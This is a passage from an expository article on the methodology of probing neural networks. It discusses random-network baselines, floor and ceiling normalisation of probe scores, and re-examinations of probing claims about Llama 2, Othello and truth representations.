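The difference of 0.18 reflects the training of all eight blocks, so it does not show that block 8 did anything in particular. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists another baseline that suits this question better, which randomises a single block and leaves the rest of the network alone. If accuracy is 0.79 at layer 7, 0.78 after the trained block 8 and 0.70 after a random block 8, then the trained block preserves the variable but does not make it easier to extract.

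The paper also lists random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation mixes the units together, so the comparison is useful for claims about single units. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation and get the same score.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A baseline gives only the lower end of a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper end, because the input may not contain enough information for any probe to do well. Let Y be the target variable, X the full input and O some simpler information contained in the input, which the researcher chooses to suit the question. For part of speech, X could be the sentence and O the word alone. For numerical targets, the two reference points are

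floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

Var(Y|O) is the variance of the target that remains once O is known, and E takes the average over inputs. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the simple information, and the ceiling is the highest it could reach from the full input. A layer computed from the input can't exceed the ceiling, but it can fall below the floor if it has lost some of the simple information. Garg calls the distance between the two reference points the headroom, and defines normalised decodability as the share of it that a probe recovers:

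U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

There is no headroom if every word in a sample has only one possible part of speech, because the word alone determines the answer and the floor is as high as the ceiling. Headroom also disappears if the words are ambiguous but someone has scrambled the sentences so that context no longer helps, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. In both cases, no probe score can show whether the network uses context to work out part of speech.

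Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies' estimates of the same effect. The input gave each study's estimate and its sampling variance (the error expected from a study of that size). The true effect also varied between studies by an amount the network had to infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variation. The simple information was the sampling variances alone. Garg then changed the data so that sampling error became the main source of variation.

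| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data, but the ceiling also fell, because the noisier studies gave less information about how much the true effect varied. The probe reached about the same share of the ceiling as before, so the drop need not mean that the network failed to represent the target. Conditional probing without a ceiling would not have shown this, since its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

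The share of headroom can stay stable even if the network handles the change poorly. The largest network's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal method that is given the amount of variation in the true effect. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the network had to infer that amount from less informative data.

Normalisation also helps when datasets have different floors. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, Garg obtained an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

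When layers of one network are tested on the same data, they all have the same floor and ceiling, so the formula rescales their scores without changing which layer is best. But it can show how much a gap between layers matters. If the ceiling is 0.95, a gap of 0.02 is a tenth of the range between floor and ceiling when the floor is 0.75, but the whole range when the floor is 0.93.

### Four claims about language models

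Garg also calculated floors for four well-known studies of what language models represent. These floors came from simple descriptions of the input, such as how often short letter sequences occur, and required no language model. For the board game Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg could not estimate the other ceilings and set them to 1 as well, which can only lower a positive share. But a better text classifier might raise the floors, so the shares are approximate.

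The scores in the table are R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Where there are two scores, the first is for a smaller version of Llama 2 and the second for the largest.

| Variable | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
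| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% / 94% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

#### Geography

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents the locations of places. For places across the world and the US, its activations predicted location much better than the spelling of the name alone. For places in New York City they did not, probably because many of the names contain a borough or a number that indicates the location.

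However, spelling is a fairly weak baseline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used word vectors that record which other words a word tends to occur with. Each word's vector is the same in every context, and no network processes the name. The table gives R² for the same places worldwide.

| Representation of the name | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 |
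| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the last token | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding of all tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average location of places in the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Layer 24 scores much higher than the embedding layer, so the blocks make location easier to extract. But the last row shows that knowing the country is enough for an almost perfect score. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama. Most of the improvement therefore comes from placing names in the right country. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, every representation tested gave predictions for that continent that were worse than guessing its average location.

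Barenholtz also tried a fixed vector for each place's Wikipedia article. This is a demanding baseline because someone has already identified the place, so places that share a name aren't confused. These vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama on the same places. Measured against this baseline, Llama achieves only about half of the possible improvement from 0.79 to a perfect score of 1. Llama's median error was still smaller, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

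#### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on sequences of Othello moves and reported in 2022 that the network represents the board. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor is the accuracy of predicting each square from who placed its disc, ignoring flips. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored below this floor, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips.

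The claim held when the probe instead predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, and a linear probe was right 99% of the time. The two versions of the target contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but converting between them requires an XOR of the owner and the turn, which a linear probe cannot compute.

The result for black and white also depends on the choice of floor. If the simple information is only the move number and the position of the square, the floor is 0.62, and the same linear probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg recommends choosing the simple information before looking at the probe scores, or reporting results for a series of increasingly detailed versions of it.

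#### Truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On two datasets of number comparisons, a classifier given only the wording predicted the truth with 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is weak evidence that the activations encode truth. Better evidence comes from testing on statements about Spanish–English translations, where probes trained on the number comparisons were right 97% of the time and the wording classifier fell to chance.

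Some of these transfers failed. Probes trained on statements about cities and tested on negated versions reached 75% in one model and 37% in a larger one. The wording classifier scored 35%, below chance, because the cues it had learned predicted the wrong label after negation. Garg does not calculate a share of headroom in such cases.

#### Users

Chen, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. They used one set of probes to read these attributes and another to steer the model. The wording of the conversations alone predicted each attribute with 92–98% accuracy. The reading probes' accuracies were all within the margin of error of this baseline, and the steering probes' were all below it.

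Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording contained clues to that attribute by design. The scores therefore don't show whether the chatbot forms a representation of its user. Testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### What it means to lose to a random network

The main objection to using random networks as a baseline is that they preserve information about the input. A proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, for the kind of transformer they studied, the layers of an untrained model almost surely have the same mutual information with part of speech as those of the trained model. Comparing the two can therefore show only whether training made the information easier for a probe to extract, not whether the information is there.

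Engineers have long used the information that random networks preserve about their inputs. In reservoir computing, they leave a network's random weights fixed and train only a simple model that reads its activations. Zhang and Bowman (2018) relate their experiments to this method in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, which compares untrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained on several language tasks. When probes were trained on all the available labels, those on the untrained network were only 3 percentage points less accurate for part of speech than those on the best trained network, and 8 points less accurate for a much finer set of grammatical labels.

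The untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than every trained one did. Zhang and Bowman think the probes used this to memorise combinations of words and their labels. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, the untrained network scored lower than all the trained ones, and even lower than simply giving each word its most common label. A layer that barely beats random networks when the probe has plenty of labelled data may therefore beat them easily when the probe has little. Repeating the comparison with less training data is a simple check.

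The method of analysis can also affect whether trained and untrained models look different. Chrupała and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of three speech models. When they combined the activations over a whole utterance, both of their methods found a clear difference. When they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of sounds at single moments, trained and untrained models looked much the same. A researcher who used only that analysis might conclude that training doesn't change how the models represent phonemes.

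A layer that fails to beat random networks may still contain the variable, and the rest of the network may rely on it. Later layers can use information that comes straight from the word vectors, even if no block has improved it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative probing result as weak evidence of absence. The sentiment experiment with BERT is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment.

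The objection is weaker when the claim is about learning. Someone who says that a model has learned a map of the world, or that training taught layer 8 to recognise parts of speech, is claiming more than the presence of the information in the input. If an untrained network gets the same score, the score does not support that claim.
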